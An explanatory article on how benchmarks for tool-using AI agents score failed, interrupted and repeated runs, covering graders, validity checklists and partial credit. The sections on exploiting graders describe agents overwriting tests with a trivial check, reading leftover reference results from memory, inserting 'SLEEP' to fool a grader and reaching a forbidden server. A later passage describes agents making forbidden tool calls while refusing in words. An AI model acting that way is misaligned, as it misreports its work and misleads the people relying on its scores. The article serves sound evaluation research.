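# How benchmarks for tool-using AI agents score failed runs and repeated trials

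## What happens in one run of an agent benchmark

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for measuring how well an AI system gets work done with tools. Each task gives the model a job, such as repairing a program or changing a customer's order, whereas older tests of language models mostly check answers to questions. The model can call functions, run commands, read the results and try something else. When it stops, software checks what it did and records a score, often just 1 for success and 0 for failure. Leaderboards and announcements of new models report the average of many such scores.

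Averaging scores is simple for runs that finish cleanly. But agents run out of time, servers crash halfway through a task, and the same agent may solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Someone has to decide how to score these cases before averaging the results.

### The parts of a benchmark

A task consists of an instruction and a criterion of success. The agent works in an environment, which is whatever its actions can change, such as a database, a file system or a copy of a website. The agent consists of a language model and a program around it, called the scaffold. The model only takes in and produces text, so it can write a request to look up an order but cannot carry out the request. The scaffold gives the model the instruction and a list of tools, executes the tool calls the model writes, and returns the results. The same model can behave quite differently in another scaffold.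 *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude developer Anthropic, therefore treats an agent's test result as the joint result of model and scaffold.

A program separate from the agent, called the evaluation harness, starts the run, stops it if it goes on too long, calls the grader and stores the results. The grader decides whether the run succeeded. It is often a piece of code, but sometimes another language model or a person. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results.

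Papers variously call one attempt at one task a run, a trial, an episode or a rollout. They also use "harness" in two senses, some for the program around the model and others for the code that administers the test. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of one author's puzzlement at a machine-learning conference, where many people explained "harness" and "scaffold" but their explanations did not converge. In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published a draft guide, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and asked the public, among other things, which terms the field should standardise. From here on, a run is one attempt by an agent at one task, from start to end, and "harness" means the evaluation harness, the code that administers the test.

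### One run, step by step

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) prints one customer-service run in full. The environment is the database of an invented online shop, with 500 customers, 50 kinds of product and 1,000 orders. The agent, which uses OpenAI's GPT-4o, has a written policy to follow and tools for reading and changing the database. A second language model plays the customer, Yusuf Rossi, working from an instruction that the agent never sees. Rossi wants to exchange two things from a delivered order: a mechanical keyboard for one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no clicky full-size keyboard with coloured backlighting, he will take one with no backlight. He wants everything settled in one go.

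Rossi opens by asking about "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address to identify him. He declines and gives his name and postcode instead, which the agent uses to look up his customer number. The agent asks what he wants to exchange, and he describes only the keyboard. The agent fetches the order and the list of keyboards, explains that the exact model is not available, and offers two others. Rossi picks the one without a backlight and confirms. The agent calls the exchange tool, which changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested" and records $3.17 to refund.

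Then Rossi brings up the thermostat. The agent finds a suitable one in stock, gets his confirmation and calls the exchange tool again. The tool returns an error because it accepts only orders with the status "delivered", and the agent's first exchange changed that status. Under the shop's policy, the exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent must collect all the items before calling it. The agent does not realize that its first exchange caused the error. It writes a note insisting that the order is delivered and transfers Rossi to a human colleague. The run ends there, after seven tool calls and seven messages to the customer, well under the cap of 30 actions.

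The grader then compares the final database with the one a correct run would have left, in which a single exchange covers both items. The two differ, so the run scores 0. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to a wrong decision by the agent, though they acknowledge that the simulated customer approved the first exchange without knowing the rule, much as a real customer would.

An agent that did nothing would also have scored 0 on this task. Only the trajectory shows that Rossi got his keyboard, that the run ended in a hand-over, and that the agent misread an error it had caused.

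### How a run can end

A benchmark can record an ending status for each run, meaning the way in which it stopped. The categories differ from one benchmark to the next, but most endings fall under one of these:

- A normal finish. The agent declares that it is done or, in τ-bench, the simulated customer sends a stop marker. The work need not be complete. In *Async-RBench* (2026), a test of agents that have several jobs running at once, the main agent's first call to the finish tool ends the run even if some results have not reached it yet.
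- A hand-over to a human. τ-bench's policy tells the agent to transfer the customer if the request lies outside its powers, and only then, so a hand-over can be the right ending. For Rossi it was the wrong one.
- A step limit. The unit varies. τ-bench counts every tool call and every message to the customer, while Async-RBench counts a response from the model as one step regardless of how many tool calls it contains, and allows the main agent 100.
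- A time limit. This is 40 minutes in *RestoreBench* (2026), where agents repair failed simulations of power grids, and eight hours in *Accelerate Bench* (2026), where they make programs run faster. Inspect, the evaluation harness of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has two clocks: according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*, one measures all elapsed time and the other leaves out waiting, for instance for an overloaded model service.
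- A token or context limit. Tokens are the word fragments in which models read and write. A run can use up its total allowance of them, outgrow the amount of text that the model can take in at once, or break off when a single reply reaches its maximum length.
- Unusable output. The model writes something that the scaffold cannot parse, or asks for an action that does not exist. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *AgentBench*, already kept separate ending categories for these two.
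- An infrastructure failure, in which the equipment spoils the run. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), a study of the command-line benchmark Terminal-Bench, lists interruptions at the model provider, authentication errors, setup timeouts and crashes of the sandbox, the sealed-off computer in which the agent works. A grader that breaks down belongs here too.

Infrastructure failures made up roughly 27% of all runs in the Terminal-Bench data. It isn't always obvious which failures belong in this category. When a machine runs out of memory, the equipment ends the run, but the agent may have started the program that used up the memory. Accelerate Bench scores out-of-memory runs as the agent's failures.

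In some benchmarks, a run's ending status shows whether the agent solved the task. RestoreBench ends a run as soon as the repair succeeds, so a timeout there always means that the agent had not solved the task. In other benchmarks, a run can reach a limit after the agent has solved the task. In *FDE-Bench* (2026), where agents configure the environment in which a piece of software will run, step and time limits ended 226 of 952 valid runs, and the task turned out to be solved in 123 of those 226. Presumably many of these agents had finished the task and were still checking their work, or had not submitted it.

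### The four choices behind a score

A benchmark's designers have to define success. In an example from Anthropic, an agent says it has booked a flight, but the airline's database holds no reservation. A grader that checks the agent's last message and one that checks the database can therefore score the same run differently. Designers also need to set a passing threshold for work of uneven quality. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests agents on digital work for ordinary users, passes a task if its overall score is at least 85% and no component of the rubric scores below 3.

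A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring unfinished runs. Inspect stops a run at its limit and grades whatever is there, which according to its manual will nearly always be wrong. Timed-out runs do somewhat better than that on Terminal-Bench, which also grades the state the agent left behind: 11.8% of the graded timeouts pass. EverydayBench instead excludes any attempt interrupted by a timeout or an execution failure, and repeats the task until one run completes without interruption. This avoids penalizing the agent for equipment failures, but an agent that timed out nine times and succeeded on the tenth attempt would get full marks, which seems hard to justify if the user is waiting.

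Accelerate Bench does not score a run that the infrastructure interrupted, and either continues it or replaces it with a new run. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) also retries only infrastructure failures, since retrying poor answers would mean picking the best of several attempts, and it reports results with and without the retries. Retries can bias a score even when they are made in good faith. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives the example of an agent with a bug that crashes it on certain kinds of input. If the harness retries every crash, the agent gets extra attempts on exactly those inputs.

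Instead of retrying an attempt that has no score, a benchmark can exclude it from the denominator. UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* gives an example of four attempts: one correct, one incorrect, one where the scoring code raised an error, and one where the grader's verdict was unreadable. Inspect reports an accuracy of one half because only the first two count in the denominator. If the third had instead crashed while the agent was working, and the harness had graded the partial result as incorrect, the accuracy would be one third.

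The last choice is how to combine repeated runs of one task. Language models generate text partly by chance, so an agent can get different results from identical starting conditions. Three measures are common, each averaged over tasks. Pass@1 is the probability that a single run succeeds, pass@k the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") the probability that all k succeed. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time. Over three runs, that agent has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

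These four choices make up the reporting rule, the procedure that turns a set of runs into a published score, including which runs it leaves out. The term comes from *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026), which examined the code of 50 popular repositories for training and evaluating models to see what happens to runs that go wrong. None of the 50 gives the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the headline score. A reader who sees two agents scored at 61% and 57% usually cannot tell how much of the gap is due to the agents and how much to the reporting rule.

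### Twenty invented runs

Suppose one agent attempts four tasks, five times each, under the same limits. The example is made up, and small enough to score by hand under any rule.

| Task | Passes | Wrong answers | Time-limit stops | Step-limit stops | Infrastructure failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 1 (final state would have passed) | 0 | 1 (sandbox crash) |
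| D | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 (model-service failure) |
| All | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A run that finishes normally is a pass if the grader accepts its final state and a wrong answer if the grader rejects it. Four runs hit a limit. Three of them left work that would fail, but the Task C run that hit the time limit had already completed the task. Nobody can know how the two runs that the infrastructure cut short would have turned out.

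Evaluators could count the stopped run in Task C as a pass, because the work was done, or as a failure, because the agent ran out of time. They could score the two infrastructure failures as zeros, drop them, or rerun them. Each choice is defensible, and they lead to different scores for the same agent.

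## How a benchmark decides that a task was done

In the table of invented runs, each run either passed or ended in a wrong answer, and these verdicts are assumed to be correct. A real grader usually checks only part of what happened, and it sometimes passes an agent that didn't do the task or fails one that did.

### What graders check

τ-bench compares the final database with a correct one, as in Yusuf Rossi's run. For some tasks it also checks that the agent told the customer certain facts. Yao and colleagues define the score of a run as a product:

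r = r_action × r_output

Here r_action is 1 if the two databases are identical, and r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain every required fact. If either is 0, the run fails.

In one task, a customer, Mei Davis, wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order, so she will take whichever saves her more money, but she wants to hear both amounts. A run passes if the only change to the database is the return of the water bottle, refunded to the right card, and the agent's messages to her contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The agent's wording doesn't otherwise affect the result, and neither does the number of records it looked up.

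This method requires each task to have exactly one correct final state. Yao and colleagues wrote the customers' instructions to allow only one, then ran each retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks with low success rates for ambiguities.

Coding benchmarks run tests to decide whether a task was done. SWE-bench gives the agent a bug report from an open-source project, and the agent writes a patch. The grader then runs the project's unit tests, which are short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. In Terminal-Bench, a test program written for the task inspects the machine after the agent stops. Each task also has a reference solution, so that maintainers can check that correct work passes.

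Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a Python plotting library whose curve-fitting function mishandled missing values. The unit test blanks out the same rows in both data columns, x and y. One agent's patch dropped the missing values from each column separately and raised an error if the columns then differed in length. The patch passed the test, but it would raise an error on any data set with missing values in x and none in y.

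For questions with a short answer, the grader can compare strings. WebArena, where agents use copies of websites, does this in two ways. An exact match rejects a correct answer that is worded differently. A substring match only requires the reference answer to appear somewhere in the reply, so it accepts a reply that lists every possible answer. WebArena therefore also uses a language model as a judge, but the judge can accept wrong answers. One question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which adds up to 53.

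Masters and colleagues measured how much the choice of grader affects the scores of such answers. They used four graders, including string rules and model judges, to score 5,064 stored answers to BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The highest and lowest scores differed by 4.17 percentage points, and the graders disagreed on 274 answers. In 26 of those cases, a judge misgraded an exact match.

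A grader can also compare the agent's tool calls with a reference list instead of checking the result. A sequence grader requires the same calls in the same order, while a set grader accepts them in any order. Both can reject an agent that reached the right result in a different way.

An agent can do what the user asked and also damage something else. AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, tests for changes that the task did not call for as well as those it did. τ-bench also catches unwanted changes because it compares the whole database. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena and OSWorld (in which agents operate a desktop computer) check only the parts of the state that matter to the task, so an agent could do extra harm and still pass.

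### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues boil these problems down to two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports a pass if and only if the agent completed the task. Together they form a chain:

has the skill ⟺ completes the task ⟺ gets a pass

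A benchmark lacks task validity if an agent without the tested skill can complete a task through a shortcut, or if a broken website stops an agent that has the skill. It lacks outcome validity if its grader passes unfinished work or rejects finished work. Its scores measure skill only if it has both kinds of validity, or if the errors happen to cancel out.

Their Agentic Benchmark Checklist turns the two conditions into yes-or-no items, such as whether the agent can access the answer key and whether the tests cover edge cases. Another 13 items cover how a benchmark reports its results. The team applied the checklist to ten widely used benchmarks and found that seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting. They then ran experiments to see how much some of these flaws could change a score.

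| Benchmark | Flaw | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline | An agent that does nothing passes impossible requests | 38% without any work |
| SWE-Lancer (freelance programming) | The agent can overwrite the tests | 100% without any work |
| KernelBench (code for graphics chips) | Random test inputs never vary in shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
| WebArena | Loose string matching and an unreliable judge | 1.4–5.2% too high |
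| OSWorld, browser tasks | Websites changed after release, breaking 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one agent |

The checklist gives every item the same weight, so a benchmark's overall mark is a poor guide to how badly its flaws can distort agents' scores. On the project website for *Establishing Best Practices for Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, SWE-Lancer gets 61.3 out of 100, slightly more than SWE-bench Verified, even though an agent can get a perfect score on SWE-Lancer without solving any tasks.

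The team also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker extracts data by slipping in a command that makes the database pause if a guess is correct, then measuring the delay. CVE-Bench's grader looked for the word SLEEP in the database log, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even where the database would never execute it. This flaw raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points.

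In another CVE-Bench task, the agent must trick the application into contacting a forbidden server. Agents passed every time in trial runs, which made the team suspicious. The team found that the agents could contact the server themselves because it was on the same internal network. Success rates fell by 10% after the team closed that route. Neither flaw would have stood out in a table of final scores, because readers would take a high success rate as a sign of a capable agent.

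### The agent that does nothing

Some τ-bench customers ask for things the policy forbids, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one. If the task also requires no output, r_action and r_output are both 1 before the agent does anything.

An agent that returns nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks, which matches 19 of the 50 airline tasks and 7 of the 115 retail tasks. It passes these tasks every time, so repeating the runs does not reveal that it did no work. Its airline score is higher than the roughly 35% that Yao and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, and higher than the 35% that Zhu gives for OpenAI's o3-mini-high in slides for a talk on the checklist. An agent that copies the entire database into its reply scores slightly higher still, at 40% on airline and 9.6% on retail, because a few tasks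 also require a fact that is bound to appear somewhere in the data.

Zhu and colleagues go too far when they write that τ-bench overestimates performance by 38%. An agent that looks up the ticket, sees that it is non-refundable and refuses deserves to pass, although the scoring rule cannot distinguish its refusal from silence. An agent that does nothing would score 38%, because it would pass the 19 tasks that require no change to the database. GPT-4o scored lower than that, so it must have failed some of those tasks. The only way to fail them is to change the database, so GPT-4o presumably made changes that the policy forbids, which is useful to know about a customer-service agent.

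Zhu and colleagues classify this case in two ways. Their introduction uses it to illustrate a failure of task validity, but their item-by-item assessment counts it against outcome validity and gives τ-bench full marks for task validity. The right classification depends on what the task is. If the task is to leave the booking alone, the silent agent has completed it without any skill, so task validity fails. If the task is to handle the customer's request, the silent agent has not completed it and the grader is wrong to pass it, so outcome validity fails. The second reading seems closer to what anyone would want from customer service, and it suggests that the grader should require the agent to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable.

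A benchmark that keeps the flaw can at least publish the score of an agent that does nothing, so that readers know what score is possible without doing any work. The checklist calls for results from a trivial agent. Of the ten benchmarks, only GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, included them, by reporting how well a search engine does.

### Correct work that fails

A grader can reject correct work by requiring something the instructions never mention. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, studied coding benchmarks that describe a task in ordinary language but grade it with tests taken from the original project. Such a test may call a function by the name the project's developers chose, so an agent that writes a correct function under another name fails.

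Ding built a program that finds these hidden requirements and ran it on SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded stages of work. In 25 of the stages, at least one test depended on a name or file path that the agent had no way to infer. Units of code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for comparable units without one. To check whether the hidden names caused the failures, Ding withheld a single hidden name from the correct solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the tests no longer compiled.

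Removing the affected tests barely changed the order of the agents on the leaderboard, but it did shift scores within individual projects. The tests favoured agents that reproduced the original names. Four other benchmarks suggest that the problem depends on how the designers wrote the tasks. A third or more of the tasks had hidden requirements when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model, but almost none did when someone had written or screened the tasks with the tests in mind.

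Terminal-Bench 2.0 had been through human review, checks by language models and a search for exploits before its release. Within months its users had filed more than 50 reports of defects. *Benchmarks as Software* describes the audit that followed, in which AI agents gathered evidence and proposed repairs, and human maintainers decided which to accept. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks and released the result as version 2.1. Some tasks had several defects:

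- In 16 tasks, the instructions and the tests disagreed. One test required the agent to leave a database file unchanged to the last byte, which the instructions did not mention.
- In 12 tasks, a software package, website or other outside resource had changed since the release.
- In 8 tasks, the environment got in the way, often because the memory or time was too tight for even the reference solution to run reliably.

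After the repairs, pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, because the old tests had been rejecting valid solutions. On one of these tasks, which is to write a single file that works as both C and Python, the rate rose from 5% to 80%. The five tasks account for about 63% of the total change in pass rates on the repaired tasks. On a typesetting task, the pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%, because a broken setup had left the old test without its reference text, so it passed work it should have rejected.

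The auditors ran 19 agents on the original and repaired versions. Individual scores moved by up to 12 percentage points and leaderboard positions by up to three places. The overall order was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.958, where 1 would mean an identical order. Stronger agents made most of the gains, because 19 of the 28 repaired tasks were hard ones that weak agents rarely solve even with a fair test. The two weakest agents scored slightly lower on the repaired version. Defects in a benchmark can therefore affect agents' scores by different amounts, and a comparison between two close competitors can depend on which version they ran.

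When instructions and tests disagree, maintainers can change either. The Chinese developer Z.ai had earlier repaired 11 of the same tasks by adding the hidden requirement to the instructions. The maintainers of version 2.1 more often changed the test to accept any correct solution, reasoning that describing what the grader expects gives away part of the answer. Changing the test seems right when nobody cares about the requirement, such as the name of a temporary file, but a requirement that matters to the user belongs in the instructions.

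τ-bench's airline tasks have a higher rate of known defects than Terminal-Bench. According to *τ-bench (airline, original)*, a page of Princeton University's agent leaderboard, 24 of the 50 tasks have problems in their grading or specification. Its companion page, *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, describes the kinds of problem: answer keys with the wrong passenger details, keys that require the agent to cancel flights the policy says it must not cancel, ambiguous requests, and bookings for dates already in the past. An agent that follows the policy perfectly will fail some of these.

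The best accuracy on the leaderboard is 58.8% on all 50 tasks and 83.1% on the 26 sound ones. The average over the 13 agents listed rises from 44% to 62%. Bad grading may not explain all of that increase, because the 24 defective tasks could also be harder. A defect also doesn't always make a task impossible to pass. An accuracy of 58.8% on 50 tasks means more than 29 passes, and only 26 tasks are sound, so the agent with that score must have passed at least three defective ones.

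It is tempting to correct for bad answer keys with a formula instead of checking each task. Zhu and colleagues do this for BIRD, where agents translate questions into database queries and about 11.65% of the reference queries are wrong. Suppose every wrong key reverses the verdict. If e is the share of wrong keys and p₀ the measured success rate, the true success rate is

p = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

This gives about 69% for the leading system, which had a measured score of 74.9%. After allowing for sampling error, Zhu and colleagues conclude that its true rank could be from 1st to 13th.

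The warning that rank is uncertain is reasonable, but the downward correction is doubtful. A correct query nearly always fails when the key is wrong, while an incorrect query passes only if it produces the same wrong result. Wrong keys should therefore cause many more false failures than false passes, which would put the true success rate above 74.9%.

### The right result by the wrong route

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that a score of 1 does not guarantee a good run. τ-bench's policy requires the agent to get the customer's explicit confirmation before it returns an order. An agent that skips this step but correctly guesses what the customer wants leaves the same database as one that asked, so it gets the same score. The customer may not mind on this occasion, but a shop that lets thousands of customers talk to the agent probably would.

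Similarly, code can work without being acceptable to reviewers. *SWE-Gate* (2026) turned human reviewers' objections to real code changes into 303 repair tasks with two sets of tests. One set checks whether the repair works, and the other checks whether it respects the reviewers' constraints, which the agent can see. Four language models in the same scaffold produced 644 working repairs, all of which would have passed a benchmark with only the usual tests, but 221 of them (about a third) violated the constraints.

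A final answer can also look better than the actions behind it. Masters and colleagues re-examined published results from GAP, a safety benchmark that records agents' written responses to harmful requests and their tool calls. The written response was safe in 4,855 runs, but in 1,002 of those the agent still made a forbidden tool call, nearly always while refusing the request in words.

### Passing by exploiting the grader

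SWE-Lancer keeps its tests in a password-protected ZIP archive. An agent can't read the tests without the password, but it can still list the file names and replace the files. It can therefore swap the real tests for one that checks whether 1 equals 1, and pass every task.

Other exploits don't involve tampering with the tests. KernelBench's grader ran the reference program before the agent's program in the same process, so the agent's program could read the correct results from leftover memory. In *SWE Refactor Bench* (Hong, Chi and colleagues, 2026), agents must move entire code bases to a different technology. Agents pass tests of the software's behaviour by copying the old implementation, so these tests cannot establish that the migration happened. The benchmark therefore first checks for the migration, then runs its behavioural tests, and then has other coding agents examine the result.

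The main argument for reclassifying such passes as failures is that a pass is supposed to mean the agent did the work, and in these cases it didn't. Anyone who uses the score to choose an agent would be misled, whether the agent cheated deliberately or stumbled on a gap in the grader. The checklist's conditions also support reclassification, since outcome validity concerns whether the agent completed the task, not its intentions.

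The argument against changing a verdict afterwards is that the designers set the rule and the agent satisfied it. Changing verdicts also gives evaluators a lot of discretion, especially if they inspect the trajectories of a surprising winner more closely than everyone else's. Some cases are borderline. An agent that reads the test file to find out what name a function should have may be cheating, or it may be doing what a sensible programmer would do with an incomplete specification.

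These are good reasons to reclassify carefully, but they don't justify leaving the passes in place. Evaluators can write down what counts as an exploit, apply that definition to every agent's runs, and publish the scores before and after. It is better still to close the gap and rerun the tasks, as the CVE-Bench team did, because a reclassified failure shows only that the agent didn't do the work in that run, and it might have been able to do the job properly.

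### The decline of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. People checked its tests to try to fix the faulty ones, and OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as more reliable than the full benchmark. It soon became the standard benchmark for coding agents in announcements of new models.

Human checking left some weak tests in place. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research that found incorrect patches passing on about 5% of the tasks. Stricter tests lowered agents' measured performance by only 2.3% but changed 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions, presumably because the leading scores were so close together. (An appendix puts the share at 40.9%, but it appears to have swapped the figures for Verified and for another subset, SWE-bench Lite.)

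In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) calls the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks and their solutions have ended up in models' training data. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview could all reproduce some of the original fixes from memory.

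The other reason was that some tests reject working solutions. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and, according to Useful Machines, found material issues with the tests or the description in 59.4% of them. OpenAI deliberately chose difficult problems, so this percentage can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, which means at least 16% of the 500 tasks have such issues.

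The two reasons reinforce each other. If a test requires a name that the description does not give, an agent that remembers the original fix can pass where an equally good programmer would fail, so high scores become evidence of memory. The Decoder points out that OpenAI may also have a strategic interest in retiring a benchmark on which rivals, especially open-weight models, look strong. That is a reason to want independent evidence, though academic researchers had complained about weak tests before OpenAI did.

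OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer, but they also come from the history of real projects and are scored with tests for the new feature. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too, and in July 2026 estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If that estimate is right, only about 70% of the tasks are sound, so some of the passes behind the 80.3% must be on broken tasks.

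In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) concludes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail that includes audit results, the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a separate score on any cleaner subset of tasks. The trail would let readers see how much of a score depends on disputed tasks, though it would not prevent defects.

### Checking the outcome or the process

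A benchmark can grade the outcome an agent produced or the process it followed to get there. This choice can affect scores more than the difference between two models does. Masters and colleagues scored the same recorded τ-bench runs by comparing databases, then by comparing sequences or sets of tool calls. Changing the grading method shifted scores by 16.9 percentage points and reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

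Yao and colleagues argue for grading outcomes because agents can take very different routes through the same task, and having people judge each conversation is slow and subjective. Comparing databases is quick and treats every agent alike. A reference list of tool calls records how one person or program solved the task, so a strict sequence grader would mark down an agent that made an extra call to double-check an order before changing it.

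Defenders of process checks can reply that how an agent does a task is sometimes part of the task. For example, it may have to ask before charging a customer's card or respect a reviewer's constraints. Zhu and colleagues recommend on their website that benchmarks use process-based measures alongside outcome-based ones.

A benchmark that checks only outcomes can still enforce a rule by building it into the environment. τ-bench does this for some of its rules. For example, the tool returns an error if an agent tries to use a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. Designers could also make the return tool require proof that the customer confirmed. But then the benchmark would no longer test whether the agent follows the rule of its own accord, which is the point of giving it a written policy. A real company's tools will not enforce every rule either. The environment could instead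 let the agent break the rule and record that it did, which amounts to checking the process.

Some process checks are also hard to automate. A program can easily detect a forbidden tool call, but deciding whether a customer agreed to something usually takes a person or a model judge. A judge that accepts 53 minutes when the correct answer is 63 will also make mistakes about consent. Its error rate needs to be measured before anyone relies on it, as Zhu and colleagues also recommend.

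On balance, a benchmark should use the outcome to decide whether the agent did the task, and process checks to cover specific rules in the instructions or policy. An agent that breaks one of these rules has not done what it was told, so the run should fail or at least be counted separately as a violation. The case for comparing a whole trajectory with a reference is much weaker, unless the benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can follow a fixed procedure.

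In the 20 invented runs, such corrections can partly cancel each other out. Nine of the runs pass, which gives a score of 45% if all the others count as failures. Suppose a reviewer finds that one of the passes on Task B skipped a required confirmation, and that both wrong answers on Task D were valid solutions that a narrow test rejected. Enforcing the confirmation rule alone lowers the score to 40%, while fixing the test alone raises it to 55%. Making both corrections changes three of the 20 verdicts but raises the score by only five points, to 50%.

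## Partial credit for work that falls short

A pass/fail grader gives the same zero to an agent that never started and to one that finished nine steps out of ten. Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks. Different forms suit different kinds of work.

Some benchmarks score the share of subgoals that the agent reached. In AgentBench's lateral thinking puzzles, for example, the agent asks yes-or-no questions to work out the story behind a strange situation, and its score is the share of the story's plot points that it has guessed by the end. Other tasks have no list of subgoals, but the agent can still make some progress before something stops it, such as when a game character collects points until it dies. The benchmark can then give credit for that progress.

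Finished work can also vary in quality. A program may run twice or ten times as fast as before, and a contest entry may come first or five-hundredth. A benchmark can use such a result directly as a continuous score or apply a threshold to convert it to a pass or fail.

### Where to put the pass mark

MLE-bench enters agents in past competitions from Kaggle, a site where people compete to build the best predictive model for a data set. Its official score depends on medals. Masters and colleagues scored one set of archived submissions against two pass marks. The agents beat the median human entrant 34.2% of the time and earned a gold medal 13.3% of the time. About three in five of the results that beat the median therefore fell short of gold.

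Changing the pass mark moved a score more than any other change of reporting rule that Masters and colleagues tried. Both pass marks are reasonable. One measures how often the agent does better than a typical competitor (34.2%), and the other measures how often it ranks with the best (13.3%). But a reader who sees only one of these figures could form a very different view of the agent from a reader who sees only the other.

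### The argument for grading beyond the pass mark

A pass mark stops separating agents once most of them clear it. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026) argue that the scoring is often to blame, although developers usually respond by calling for harder tasks. They examined released runs from eight benchmarks and found two problems with pass/fail scores.

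One argument for partial credit is that pass/fail scoring is too coarse. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 percentage points of each other, and no two differ statistically significantly. Errors in the tests are also larger than the gaps between neighbours on the leaderboard, which are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points. Stricter tests reject 17.7% of the median agent's passing patches, and this share varies between agents by about two points. Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified also fail to separate neighbouring agents in their top tens.

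This complaint seems right, but partial credit may not solve the problem. Dong and colleagues also suggest better tests, more tasks and more runs. They examined 30 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found none whose tests measured a quantity that could serve as a finer score.

Dong and colleagues also object that pass/fail scoring is capped at the reference, the solution or human result that sets the standard. A run that far exceeds the reference scores the same as one that barely matches it. Numerical results for each run had been released for the remaining five benchmarks, so Dong and colleagues could score the same runs in several ways. A capped score gives partial credit below the reference, and an open score also gives extra credit above it. The table shows how many tiers each method finds among the top ten agents. A tier is a group of agents whose scores are statistically indistinguishable,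 so more tiers mean a finer ranking.

| Benchmark | Reference | Runs that beat it | Pass/fail | Capped | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | Median human | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster numerical programs) | Reference program | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster real projects; seven models) | Expert's speedup | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | Gold medal | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |
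| Tasks from the evaluator METR | Human result | 3.7% | 3 | 3 | no data |

The result is clearest on ALE-Bench, where five models beat the median human on 39 of the 40 problems, so pass/fail puts the whole top ten in one tier. The open score separates them into three tiers, but so does a score that rewards only the margin above the reference. The gain therefore came from crediting work that exceeded the standard, and credit for work that fell short added nothing. On SWE-fficiency, the gain came from crediting work that fell short, and credit for exceeding the standard added nothing. On MLE-bench, pass/fail already separated the models, and both graded scores made the ranking less clear. The method of averaging also matters. SWE-fficiency's official score is continuous, but it produces only one tier because failed tasks dominate its average.

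Designers could raise the pass mark instead. On ALE-Bench, requiring agents to match the contest winner splits the top ten of the newer models into two tiers. But 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 would then score zero on every problem, so the benchmark could no longer measure how much the field had improved.

### The log-ratio score

For results such as speed or contest points, Dong and colleagues propose this score for each task:

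score = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the agent's result, J_base is a baseline that earns 0, and J_ref is the reference, which earns 1. G is 1 if the work passes a validity check and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the task is to speed up a program, and an expert made it four times as fast. The baseline is the original speed, so J_base is 1 and J_ref is 4. An agent that doubles the speed scores log 2 / log 4 = 0.5. An eightfold speedup scores 1.5. A hundredfold speedup would score 3.3, but the formula caps scores at 3. If the faster program gives wrong results, G is 0 and so is the score.

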